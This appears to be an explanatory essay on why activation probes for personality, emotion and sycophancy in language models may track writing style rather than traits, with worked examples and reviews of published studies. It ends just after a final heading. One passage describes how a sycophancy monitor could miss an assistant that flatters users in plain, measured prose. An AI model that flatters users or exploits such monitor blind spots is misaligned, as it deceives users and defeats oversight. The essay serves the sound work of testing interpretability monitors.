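# Surface style as a confound in personality probing: testing probes with hidden and unexpressed traits

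## What a personality probe measures

A personality probe is a small classifier that estimates a personality trait, such as extraversion, from the internal numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Researchers train a probe on labeled examples, then apply it to new text or to the model's own answers. They hope it will detect more about character than the wording shows, but the internal numbers also encode the wording, and a probe can do well on a test by responding to that alone.

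Suppose a language model writes a hundred short speeches by extraverts and a hundred by introverts. The extraverts gush ("You HAVE to come tonight!!!") and the introverts speak in short, flat sentences. A probe trained on these speeches sorts new ones of the same kind almost perfectly. But it gives a high extraversion score to a recluse who avoids everyone and posts excited reviews of model trains, and a low score to a union organizer who spends every evening in company and talks in dry, clipped sentences. The probe responds to exclamation marks, which happened to go along with extraversion in the training speeches.

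### Activations and the two common probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per token at each one. A token's activation also depends on the tokens before it, so it can carry information about who is speaking and what an earlier description established about them.

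Anyone building a probe therefore has to choose a layer and a set of tokens. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) built probes for the Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness) in Llama 3.3 70B. They took activations from three places: the last token of the prompt, the average over the whole prompt, and the average over the model's answer. The choice of tokens matters because an average over the answer includes everything the model wrote, even its exclamation marks, while the last token of the prompt comes before the model has written anything.

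The simplest probe is a mean-difference vector. Collect activations from text with the trait and from text without it, average each pile, and subtract:

v = mean(a with the trait) − mean(a without the trait)

Here a is an activation and v is a direction in the same space. To score a new activation, multiply it by v entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the length of v:

score = (v · a) / |v|

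A higher score means the activation lies further toward the trait side. To get a yes-or-no answer, one sets a threshold, for instance halfway between the scores of the two training averages. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes such directions for traits such as sycophancy, taken from the difference between answers that show the trait and answers that do not.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a variant of this method for emotions rather than traits in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged activations over short stories from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across 171 emotions. They noticed that things unrelated to emotion sometimes changed the scores, so they found the main directions along which activations varied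 on emotionally neutral transcripts and removed these from the emotion vectors. They think some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

Logistic regression, the other common probe, learns a weight for each entry of the activation and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(trait) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible. A probability above 0.5 means the trait is classified as present. If the labels are graded rather than yes-or-no, linear regression serves the same purpose. Frising and Balcells fitted s = w · a + b, where s is a character's score on a personality questionnaire. They first averaged the activations of all characters with the same score to cancel out individual quirks.

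To see why the organizer scores low, suppose an activation had only two entries, one that rises with exclamation marks and one that rises when the character is outgoing. The average extravert in the training speeches sits at (4, 1) and the average introvert at (0, 0), so v = (4, 1). Leaving out the division by length, the typical extravert scores 4×4 + 1×1 = 17, the typical introvert scores 0, and the halfway threshold is 8.5. The organizer, at (0, 1), scores 1, and the recluse, at (4, 0), scores 16. Logistic regression fitted to the same two points, with the usual penalty on large weights, gives weights in the same four-to-one ratio. Both methods give the most weight to whatever separates the training groups most, and the data don't show which of the separating features the label was meant to describe. Testing on fresh speeches from the same source won't expose the mistake, because exclamation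 marks and outgoing characters occur together in those speeches too.

### Traits, states and what shows

Part of the difficulty also arises in judging human personality. In his 2012 article *Accurate Personality Judgment*, the psychologist David Funder defines traits as patterns of thinking, feeling and acting that are fairly stable over time and across situations. States, such as anger, are temporary. Expression is the part of a trait or state that other people can observe. For example, an extravert sitting alone in a waiting room is still an extravert, even though an observer couldn't tell.

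Funder's realistic accuracy model describes four steps that must all succeed for an observer to judge a trait correctly. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a chapter from his W. W. Norton textbook, explains that the person must do something relevant to the trait, the behavior must be available to the observer, and the observer must detect it and interpret it properly. Situations differ greatly in how much trait-relevant behavior they bring out. For example, extraverts and introverts behave very differently at a party but much the same on a bus, where almost everyone just sits.

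Hirschmüller and colleagues tested this in a 2015 experiment, *Accurate Judgments of Neuroticism at Zero Acquaintance*. They filmed fifty people in a socially stressful situation and in three situations less relevant to neuroticism, then showed the clips to strangers. The strangers judged neuroticism significantly more accurately from the stressful clips. Those were the only clips in which neuroticism predicted both how nervous people looked and how nervous they sounded. The other clips gave observers fewer cues to neuroticism, so their lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean they were worse judges.

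Workplace research has a similar idea, called trait activation. In *A personality trait-based interactionist model of job performance*, Tett and Burnett (2003) distinguish five features of a job that affect whether a trait is expressed: demands, distracters, constraints, releasers and facilitators. A quiet employee may be an introvert, or an extravert whose job gives them no chance to talk.

Text can be weak evidence of personality, even for human judges. In *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation*, observers' ratings of extraversion correlated with people's self-reports at 0.42 when based on offline conversation, but at only 0.16 when based on online chat. The observers could not judge any of the other traits accurately from chat.

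A probe works on the model's internal activations, which a bystander can't see, so it might detect a trait even when the character has no occasion to show it. But in humans, some neural signs of a trait seem to appear only after a fitting cue. *Patterns of theta oscillation reflect the neural basis of individual differences* cites a case in which greedy people's brains responded less strongly to wins and losses once researchers had brought the idea of greed to mind. This proves nothing about language models, but it makes it less safe to assume that a trait is present in the activations when the character isn't showing it.

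Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at the current token. The vectors do not, on their own, track a particular character's feelings over time, although the model can recover that information by attending to earlier tokens. This may not hold for traits, but if it does, a probe might fail to detect extraversion in an extraverted character who is explaining how to fix a tap.

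### Three things called the model's personality

"The model's personality" is ambiguous in a way that human personality mostly isn't, because a language model can write as anybody.

A personality probe may measure the target trait, the one that the context assigns to a character. For example, a preamble introduces Nadia, who loves crowds, and the model writes her lines. Ground truth is easy to establish here because whoever wrote the preamble chose the trait. It is less clear for famous characters. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional people, from Tony Soprano to Hermione Granger, and used the answers as labels, so the labels reflect the model's own picture of each character. In a dialogue, researchers also have to specify which speaker's trait they mean. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), discussing the Claude Sonnet 4.5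 results, notes that the model has separate representations for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's.

It may instead mean the displayed trait, which is what the words on the page convey. The right standard here is the verdict of readers who see only the text, provided they agree with one another. Their agreement does not mean they are right about the person. The W. W. Norton chapter describes a study by Blackman and Funder in which judges watched between 5 and 30 minutes of videotaped conversation. With more footage, agreement among the judges barely changed, from 0.24 to 0.26, while their agreement with the targets' self-descriptions rose from 0.21 to 0.27. Funder's explanation is that first impressions rest on stereotypes the judges share. These stereotypes are a source of error in measuring the target trait, but they are close to being what a measure of the displayed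 trait should capture, since a text displays extraversion partly by sounding the way readers expect extraverts to sound.

Or it may mean how the model itself tends to behave across many situations when nobody has assigned it a character. This is the hardest of the three to determine. Psychologists who study the accuracy of judgments about people do not trust any single criterion. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* lists agreement between self and others, agreement among others, and successful prediction of behavior, and, following Funder, recommends using as many of them as possible. The natural counterpart for a model would combine its questionnaire answers, ratings by people who have used it, and counts of what it does in situations where the trait could show.

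*Profile-LLM* (Dai, Shie and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark of realistic scenarios, each with four possible responses, two typical of people high in a trait and two typical of people low in it. A model's score is the share of questions on which it picks a high-trait response for both the original and a reworded version. Without any added prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.289 on extraversion. With a written profile of an extraverted person in the prompt, it scored 0.719. For neuroticism, the corresponding profile raised the score from 0.163 to 0.870. The model's weights were the same throughout. The unprompted scores are some evidence about the model's own tendency, though multiple-choice answers are a narrow slice of behavior. The scores with a profile concern the character it describes.

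Researchers can shift from one meaning of "personality" to another without noticing. Frising and Balcells define a model's personality as the set of differences that users perceive between models, such as ChatGPT's habit of offering unrequested help, which Claude rarely does. This definition refers to the model's own tendencies, or close to it. But their training labels belong to fictional characters described in the prompt. They then tested the probes on prompts that asked the model to answer in keeping with particular adjectives, so the prompt again described the trait. The probes separated the adjectives cleanly, which is decent evidence that the directions track what a prompt says about a character. It leaves open whether the probes would rank two assistants correctly with no character in the prompt. Their steering results hint at a gap between described traits and the model's own tendencies.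 Adding the extraversion direction to the model's activations changed which self-descriptions the model picked when the prompt contained no character, but had no observable effect when the prompt contained an extraverted one.

### Wording and content

A personality probe that scores well may be detecting the target trait, the displayed trait, or the model's own tendency. We cannot tell which from the score alone, because in most training text the target and displayed traits coincide, and both come with a distinctive writing style.

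The distinction between wording and content applies to all of these meanings. Wording is the surface of a text: its vocabulary, punctuation, length, tone and format. Content is what the text and its context imply about the character, however the writer phrases it. "I ate out with friends every night this week" implies a sociable person without using any excited words. Wording can also be a valid cue to personality. Dai and colleagues point to a long line of research in which word choice and sentence structure correlate with people's Big Five scores. A probe that relies only on wording will therefore often be right, but it will go wrong when the wording doesn't match the trait, as with the organizer and the recluse.

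Wording alone can distinguish emotions quite well. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objected that studies claiming to find emotion circuits had relied on explicit emotion keywords, so a circuit might be detecting the word "devastated" and not the feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues guarded against this by forbidding the story writer to name the emotion or use direct synonyms. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, then showed that this safeguard is weaker than it looks. He represented each story by averaging static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that reflect which words tend to appear near each other. The average ignores word order, and no language model processes the story. On twelve emotions, in stories written under the same no-naming rule, mean-difference directions built from these averages reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. AUC is the chance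 that a randomly chosen story with the emotion scores higher than a randomly chosen story without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

Barenholtz's result shows that successful decoding alone does not prove that a model has worked out how a character feels. However, his figures do not directly measure the Claude vectors. The original stories were not public, so he used stories that a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, had written to the same instructions. Vocabulary also depends on a story's content as well as its style. A story about grief will mention funerals, and a funeral is a fair reason to infer grief.

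Sofroniew and colleagues, by contrast, found evidence that emotion vectors can respond to content. They took sentences such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion scores changed with the dose, even though the wording stayed nearly the same. A convincing test of a trait probe would likewise need to vary the character's disposition while keeping the writing style constant, or the reverse.

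What a probe measures matters most to people who want to use it in practice. Anthropic proposes using persona vectors to monitor whether a model's personality drifts during a conversation or over training, and to flag training data likely to cause unwanted traits. It also suggests that a highly active sycophancy vector could warn users that they may not be getting a straight answer. Suppose such a vector had mostly learned a writing style. It would be highly active for a cheerful assistant that gives honest feedback, and barely active for one that flatters its users in measured academic prose. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant could mistake a change in emoji and exclamation marks for a change in character. Someone who suspects that a model's text is misleading would learn little from the probe beyond what they could learn by reading the text.

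## How expressive training text ties a trait to a way of writing

To train a probe, researchers need texts with labels they can trust. The simplest way to get them is to have a language model write text that makes the trait obvious to any reader. But a writer makes a trait obvious partly through writing style, so the trait and the style appear together in the training text.

The way three published datasets were built, two for traits and one for emotions, shows where a stylistic cue can enter the training text. Measuring how much a cue contributes to the finished direction takes separate experiments, so most claims about particular cues based only on how the datasets were built are inferences.

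### Word choice as a marker of personality

Writing style is related to personality. In 1999 the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King counted categories of words in people's essays. According to *Using Nuances of Emotion to Identify Personality* (2013), they found that agreeable writers used more positive emotion words and fewer articles, and neurotic writers used more negative emotion words and more first-person pronouns. Mairesse and colleagues (2007) improved on these features and released their system online. Their features include words per sentence, words longer than six letters, punctuation, swearing, and social words such as "chat" and "friend".

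Schwartz and colleagues (2013) used an open-vocabulary approach, looking for any words that correlate with a trait instead of starting from fixed categories. Dai and colleagues cite the study among those showing that Big Five scores can be recovered from social media vocabulary. *On the Effectiveness of Creating Conversational Agent Personalities Through Prompting* (2023) reports that Koutsoumpis and colleagues later linked twenty word categories to the Big Five, both in people's ratings of themselves and in other people's ratings of them.

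These lists mix wording with content. Someone who often writes "friend" is probably telling us something about their social life, whereas using few articles is only a feature of how someone writes. Both cues carry information, so a probe that ignored wording altogether would lose evidence.

Extraverts and introverts overlap a great deal in how they write, and observers who read online chat could barely judge extraversion from it. Nothing in an instruction to write as an extravert requires a language model to keep the difference this small, so the model will probably make nearly every extravert gush. Gushing would then be a nearly infallible sign of extraversion in the training text, although it is only slightly informative about real people.

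### Opposite instructions and a judge

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published the persona-vector pipeline, which several other groups have since reused. It runs automatically from just a trait's name and description. According to Anthropic, Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make up facts), and also tried politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. They used two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

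*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao et al., 2026) applies the pipeline to the Big Five. From a description of the trait, a strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). One prompt in each pair elicits the trait and the other suppresses it. The same model writes a rubric for scoring answers and forty questions likely to bring the trait out, half for building the vector and half for checking it. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a third model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores how strongly each answer expresses the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers then compute a mean-difference vector from the activations over the two groups of answers.

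Style can enter at the first step, when the trait is described. Feng and colleagues define the outgoing pole of extraversion as "talkative" and the solitary pole as "reserved". Their definition of self-interest, the low pole of agreeableness, includes "straightforward communication". When a model writes prompts from these definitions, the prompts will specify a way of talking as well as a disposition.

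The prompts can also tie a trait to a way of writing. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) applies a version of the pipeline to the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and includes an example for empathy. One prompt instructs the model to respond with compassion and genuine care. The opposing prompt instructs it to respond with detachment, "focusing only on facts and dismissing their emotional state as irrelevant". This removes empathy but also requires a factual register. A kind doctor who sticks to the facts would therefore sound like the unempathetic answers despite being empathetic.

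The trait words in the prompt may also affect the vector, even when researchers average activations only over the answer, because those activations still depend on the prompt. Part of the vector could therefore encode that the prompt asked for compassion, which would not help detect compassion in a character whom no prompt describes as compassionate.

The target model then writes its answers, and its own stereotypes shape them. One of Karny and colleagues' questions was "A close friend just lost their job unexpectedly. How would you support them?" A model will probably write long, gentle paragraphs under the compassionate prompt and a brisk list of steps under the detached one, so the two groups would differ in length and format as well as empathy. Karny and colleagues averaged over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, which keeps long answers from counting more than short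 ones but doesn't remove the difference in format.

Feng and colleagues found a hint that their vectors capture whatever tends to occur together in text. The vectors for nervousness and carelessness pointed partly in the same direction, although the traits belong to different Big Five dimensions. The researchers suspect that text often describes anxiety alongside poor attention or clumsiness.

They also tested whether the choice of prompt writer mattered. Steering scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark with prompts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8.93 with prompts from a tiny Qwen model, so the recipe does not depend on the quirks of one prompt writer. But this test would not detect a stereotype that all the writers share, such as the chatty extravert.

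Karny and colleagues generated 400 answers per trait and filtered them by the judge's score, keeping answers from the positive prompts only if they scored above 50 and answers from the negative prompts only if they scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes a similar cutoff, taken from Chen and colleagues, which also requires that answers be coherent. The filter is meant to remove answers that ignore their instruction and would otherwise carry the wrong label. But the judge scores only the text. Suppose one answer to the question about the friend reads "I'd cover her rent until March." The offer is generous, but the tone is flat. If the judge gives it 40 for empathy, the filter removes one of the few examples that could have trained the probe to distinguish empathy from a warm tone.

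How strongly the output displays a trait also determines which layer is used. Feng and colleagues compared five layers of a Qwen model by steering with the vectors and scoring the output. They chose layer 20, which averaged 71.4, while the others averaged between 50.5 and 56.9. That is sensible if the goal is to make a model sound outgoing, but it doesn't establish that layer 20 is the best place to read a disposition that the character isn't showing.

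Steering has the same limit as proof that a vector is the right one. Adding twice the outgoing vector raised the judge's score for outgoingness from 45.4 to 97.7, which is strong evidence that the vector controls the displayed trait. Feng and colleagues checked their scores against other judge models and human experts, but all of these judges were reading the output. In one of their examples, a food truck owner who is short of time replies to an invitation. His reply begins "Thanks for reaching out, and I really appreciate the offer" without steering and "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" with it. The steered reply suits him better, but much of the improvement is a change of register.

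For some traits, this is not a problem. One of the eight dimensions that Karny and colleagues measured was formality, which is a property of wording, so a formality vector should respond to wording.

### Fictional characters and their questionnaires

Frising and Balcells prompted Llama 3.3 70B with character descriptions rather than blunt instructions to "be like this" or "be the opposite". The model first filled in the 50-item questionnaire as each of the 406 characters and wrote a short explanation of every answer in the character's voice. These explanations became the character's description. In a second round, the researchers told the model to answer one of ten general questions concisely and in a manner consistent with a description. Personality could show in the answers to some questions, such as one about a difficult decision, but hardly in the answers to others, such as "What are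 the three primary colors?"

They recorded activations at every layer and fitted a separate regression for each trait at each layer. All the characters answered the same ten questions, so a question's topic could not reveal the trait. The labels are also graded, which should make the directions depend less on caricatures at the two extremes.

But the descriptions captured the characters' voices as well as their traits. Tony Soprano's says he cares about how people are "doin'" and protects "'em". Lady Mary Crawley's, from *Downton Abbey*, mentions a sophisticated vocabulary "as is befitting of my upbringing and social standing". Frising and Balcells were aware of the risk and had ChatGPT-5 guess who these two characters were. Its first guess was right both times, with a stated confidence of 95%. The descriptions evidently convey region, class and period as well as personality. The 406 characters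 come from only a few dozen books, films and series, so at least one of these features very likely correlates with one of the five traits.

The voice carries over even into answers that have little to do with personality. When a smaller Llama model was asked to name the primary colors as Tony Soprano, it named them and added, "Next thing you know, you'll be askin' me what the alphabet is." Any average over the tokens of that answer includes the dropped *g* in "askin'."

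The questionnaire itself creates a subtler link. Two of its ten openness items are "I have a rich vocabulary" and "I use difficult words". Lady Mary agrees that she uses difficult words and Tony disagrees. Two of the extraversion items are "I don't talk a lot" and "I have little to say". Part of the trait score therefore measures how the character talks, so balancing the texts could not fully separate the trait from the way of talking unless the questionnaire also changed.

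Averaging the activations of characters who share a score doesn't remove anything that varies with the score, including a manner of speaking that goes along with the trait. It also leaves few data points. Ten items scored from 1 to 5 can add up to only 41 different totals, so each question yields at most 41 averages per trait, while an activation in a model of this size has thousands of entries. Many different directions can fit so few points perfectly, so a good fit on the training data is weak evidence of which one the regression has found.

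The results on new material are more informative. The directions separated trait adjectives best in the middle to late layers, where one would expect meaning to matter more than spelling. Directions for different traits were also nearly at right angles. This is evidence against the simplest style confound, in which one general quality, such as liveliness, drives all five probes, but each trait could still have its own style.

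Steering gives another hint about whether the directions mostly capture style. As steering strength increased, the direction from the prompt average reliably moved the model's self-descriptions in steps from introverted to extraverted, while the direction from the last token of the prompt never fully reversed them. Frising and Balcells inspected the open-ended answers and saw little difference with steering, whatever its strength. If the directions were mostly style, one might expect at least the style of those answers to change. This is only weak evidence, because the steering was applied to a single token and stronger steering turned the output into gibberish.

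### Stories that may not name the emotion

Of the three datasets, the one that Sofroniew and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was made with the most care over wording, though it covers emotions rather than traits. The model wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph each for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, for a total of 205,200. The topics are everyday situations, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence. Every emotion has the same 100 topics, so subtracting the average across emotions removes the effect of the topic. The researchers also asked for a mix of first-person and third-person narration and for varied phrasing.

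Besides forbidding the emotion word and its direct synonyms, the researchers told the model to use actions, bodily sensations, tone of voice, thoughts and surroundings instead. The emotion still had to be "clearly conveyed to the reader". The ban therefore removes one cue and leads the model to replace it with others it already has available.

Sofroniew and colleagues published five randomly chosen stories for each of twelve emotions. In four of the five stories about surprise, someone's jaw goes slack or mouth falls open. In four of the five about calm, something is "steady" or "even", whether it is breathing, a voice, knife strokes or progress on a blueprint. Two of the five nervous characters wipe their palms on their jeans, and so does one of the desperate ones. Five stories per emotion are too few to estimate how common these details are across the dataset, but they show how much repetition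 the ban allows.

A slack jaw is a fact about the character rather than wording in the narrow sense, and it is a fair reason to infer surprise, but it describes what the character displays. If every angry person in the stories cracks a mug or kicks a toolbox, the resulting vector can't be used to distinguish being angry from showing anger. Tone has the same effect within individual sentences. For a companion set of dialogues, the researchers explicitly told the model to make the speakers' emotions evident in their word choices and tone.

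Sofroniew and colleagues worked out which next tokens each finished vector makes more or less likely. The sad vector makes "tears" and "lonely" more likely, and exclamation marks are among the tokens it suppresses most. The angry vector makes a common swear word more likely. These effects on the model's output may not match what the vectors respond to in a text, but they suggest that the vectors partly encode punctuation and vocabulary. This isn't a mistake when sad people do use fewer exclamation marks, but it could lead to one when a miserable character writes cheerful messages to keep her family from worrying.

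The vectors responded most strongly to the parts of a story where a reader would infer the emotion or see it expressed, so they are unlikely to track mainly length, format or the narrator's general vocabulary. They could still track gestures, because the gestures appear in those same parts. The researchers also removed the main directions of neutral text, but this can hardly remove the influence of a gesture such as a slack jaw, which neutral text never contains.

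### The arithmetic of a mixed direction

A small calculation shows how much damage an imperfect link between trait and style can do. In the case of the organizer and the recluse, exclamation marks and an outgoing character always occurred together in training. Real data have exceptions, so suppose now that an activation has two parts:

activation = T·a + S·b

T is 1 if the character has the trait and 0 if not, and S is 1 if the text has the typical style and 0 if not. The trait direction a and the style direction b are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 3, so style has a larger effect than the trait. The typical style appears in 95% of the texts whose character has the trait and in 5% of the others.

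The average activation is a + 0.95b for the trait texts and 0.05b for the others. Subtracting gives the mean-difference vector:

v = a + 0.9b

A text's score is its activation multiplied by v, again without dividing by length. The trait contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the score, and style contributes 0.9 × 3 × 3 = 8.1. The threshold halfway between the two group averages is 4.55.

| Text | How common | Score with v = a + 0.9b | Verdict | Score with v = a |
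|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait and style | 95% of trait texts | 9.1 | Trait | 1 |
| Trait, no style | 5% of trait texts | 1 | No trait (wrong) | 1 |
| Style, no trait | 5% of other texts | 8.1 | Trait (wrong) | 0 |
| Neither | 95% of other texts | 0 | No trait | 0 |

The probe is 95% accurate on data of this kind, with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.9975. But it misclassifies every character who has only the trait or only the style, so its accuracy would be zero on a test set made up entirely of such characters.

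The trait is still present in v. Among texts without the style, those with the trait score 1 and those without it score 0, so a comparison that holds style fixed would show the difference. In a real model, where scores vary for many other reasons, a difference of 1 could be hard to see next to a style effect of 8.1.

Balancing the data solves the problem in this example. If half the texts in each group have the style, the averages are a + 0.5b and 0.5b, and their difference is a. Any other share also works if it is the same in both groups. With the vector a and a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies all four kinds of text correctly, as the last column of the table shows.

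Approximate balance may not be enough. If the shares differ by d, the vector is a + d·b, and style adds 9d to the score. If the two shares also add up to 100%, as 95% and 5% do, the halfway threshold is (1 + 9d)/2. A hidden trait scores 1, so it exceeds the threshold only if d is below 1/9. The probe therefore detects hidden traits when the split is 55% to 45%, but again misses all of them when it is 60% to 40%. The more strongly style affects the activations, the closer the balance has to be.

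Filtering the answers with a judge ties the trait more closely to the style. Suppose 80 of 100 answers with the trait are in the typical style, and the judge rejects 16 of the other 20 because the trait doesn't show clearly enough. Of the 84 answers that remain, 80, or 95%, have the style. Suppose also that 20 of 100 answers without the trait are in that style, and the judge rejects 16 of them. The filter has then turned an 80/20 split into the 95/5 split of the example.

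*Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of safety in models with assigned personas, uses 200 pairs of sentences for each Big Five trait. Each pair has one sentence high in the trait and one low, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. The researchers subtracted the activations within each pair and averaged the differences. Subtraction cancels whatever the two sentences share, so it ought to remove the matched cues. But two sentences with the same topic and structure can differ in personality only if some of the words differ, and the word that makes a sentence outgoing may also make it sound excited.

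All of this assumes that the trait adds the same a to the activation whether or not the character shows it. If a model encodes extraversion only while a character is acting extraverted, a probe can't find the trait in text where it is hidden, however well the researchers balanced the probe's training data.

### When logistic regression can escape

A mean-difference vector includes every average difference between the groups. Logistic regression can be less affected by style, because it adjusts its weights to reduce errors on individual texts, including the exceptions. In the example, which has no random variation, it can avoid the style confound completely. The activation's component along a is 1 for every trait text and 0 for every other text, so a probe that uses a alone makes no errors. With little or no penalty on large weights, the fit will move toward that probe.

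Noise changes this. Suppose the probe can read style without error but gets only a noisy reading r of the trait. This reading averages 1 when the trait is present and 0 when it is absent, and varies around these values in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With equal numbers of trait and other texts, the best possible estimate is

log-odds of the trait = (r − 0.5)/σ² ± 2.94

where 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 95/5. The sign is plus if the style is present and minus if it is absent. Log-odds above zero mean a probability above 0.5. With enough data, this is also the formula that logistic regression will settle on.

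Take a character with a hidden trait and a typical reading of r = 1. If σ is 0.3, the formula gives a probability of 93% that the trait is present, and the probe finds it. If σ is 0.5, the probability falls to 28%, and the probe reports no trait. The turning point is at about 0.41. Nothing has gone wrong with the fitting in the second case. The trait reading alone would be right 84% of the time and style is right 95% of the time, so a classifier that wants to do well on this data should lean on style. (It would be a poor choice only for someone who cares about the exceptions.)

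The usual penalty on large weights makes the probe even more likely to rely on style than on the trait. Because a is a third as long as b, the probe needs a weight three times as large along a as along b to shift the log-odds by the same amount. The penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it is nine times as large when the probe relies on the trait as when it relies on style.

A probe also needs enough exceptions to learn to separate the trait from the style. If style matches the trait in 95% of a hundred speeches by extraverts and a hundred by introverts, only ten speeches are exceptions. With 4,096 entries in an activation, the probe can classify those ten correctly in many accidental ways, such as by using a name or a topic that happens to occur in them. It could then reach perfect accuracy in training and still misclassify the next extravert who talks in short, flat sentences.

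If the trait and the style always appear together in the training texts, a probe that relies on the trait and a probe that relies on the style give the same answer for every text, and no fitting method can distinguish them. The only remedy is to add texts in which one appears without the other.

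## What experiments show about style in personality directions

Few personality experiments include texts in which a trait appears without its usual style, or the style without the trait. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently, but they studied how another language model judged the dialogue and did not examine activations. Most steering studies rely on such judges, so it matters how easily tone changes the scores.

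### Tone and a judge's trait scores

Nagao and colleagues had GPT-5.2 play a speaker in ten-turn conversations. In the prompt, they assigned the speaker one Big Five trait or none, and one of three roles: chat partner, electronics store salesperson, or electronics store customer. They also either left the style open, asked for as much emotion as possible, or asked for as much rationality as possible. They generated 20 dialogues for each of the 54 combinations, or 1,080 in English, and repeated everything in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the speaker's lines on each trait from 1 to 5.

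Style changed the scores even when the prompt assigned no trait. In the English chats, the emotional style raised agreeableness and lowered conscientiousness and emotional stability. The rational style raised conscientiousness and lowered extraversion and openness. Roles had effects too. Speakers with no assigned trait came across as more conscientious in the store and more open in a casual chat.

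The table gives the estimated share of the variation in the English scores that each factor explains on its own. Chance and interactions between the factors account for the rest.

| Trait being scored | Assigned trait | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

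For three of the five traits, an instruction about style affected the judge's assessments more than an instruction about the trait itself. The exact shares depend on how forceful the instructions were, so they shouldn't be taken as facts about the traits. "As emotional as possible" is an extreme request, while the conscientiousness prompt was a mild list of adjectives such as "efficient" and "organized". The trait prompts also described style. The one for extraversion included "talkative" and "enthusiastic", so part of the first column probably reflects style as well.

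The agreeableness figure is the least reliable. When a second model, o3-mini, scored the same English dialogues, its scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness, and no human raters took part.

In casual chat, the emotional style made speakers with assigned conscientiousness seem less conscientious, but in the store it did not. This may be because a sale gives conscientious speakers a task in which they can show care whatever their tone, for example by asking whether the microwave will fit on the counter. The study did not test this explanation.

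### Probes compared with the words alone

One way to check a probe is to train a second classifier on the words alone and compare how well the two perform. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this check for a Big Five probe. The closest work is *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025), a study of first impressions that probed for the warmth and competence a chatbot user conveys in a single message.

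They worked with three small models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B. Each model wrote about 275,000 messages from imaginary users described with words such as "friendly and meticulous". Linear probes at every layer then predicted from the activations whether the description was warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. The text-only baseline was a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order. The best probes reached F1 scores of 75 to 90 for warmth and 75 to 85 for competence, and they beat the baseline at most layers. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 100 is perfect.)

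This does not show that the probes detect more than wording. The word-count baseline scored nearly 20 points higher on warmth than on competence, and Deas and McKeown suggest that competence shows more in stylistic differences that word counts capture poorly. One message from a "caring, unintelligent" user begins "hey i dont no alot bout computors". A probe can outperform word counts on such a message by detecting the bad spelling, which is still a surface feature.

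Their most telling experiment ran the Llama-3.1 8B probes on pairs of texts with matching content, one in African American Language and one in White Mainstream English. The probes rated the African American Language versions significantly less competent and, to a lesser extent, less warm. Since the content matched, the wording must explain most of the difference. Many readers hold the same prejudice, so some sensitivity to dialect makes sense in a probe for how a writer comes across, but not in a probe for how competent the writer actually is.

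*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) provides another text-only comparison, this time for sycophancy in single answers, which is more a behavior than a lasting trait. A classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97. The activation probes did better by only 0.01 to 0.03 in Gemma-3-12B and by 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. These numbers don't support the paper's conclusion that the Llama activations contain some information that the text does not. The word-frequency classifier largely ignored word order and used only the answer, while activations can also reflect the question. It is hard to tell whether an answer flatters someone without knowing what they said.

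Ordinary reading comprehension can produce a much larger gap. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from words and word pairs. It attributes the difference to features such as negation and sarcasm, which depend on how words combine.

A narrow gap doesn't prove that a probe fails to track sycophancy, either. If the words alone are nearly enough to predict the label, even a probe that tracked sycophancy perfectly could score only slightly higher. The comparison shows how easy a dataset is, and a high score on an easy dataset is little evidence that the probe tracks sycophancy.

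### Steering and manner of speech

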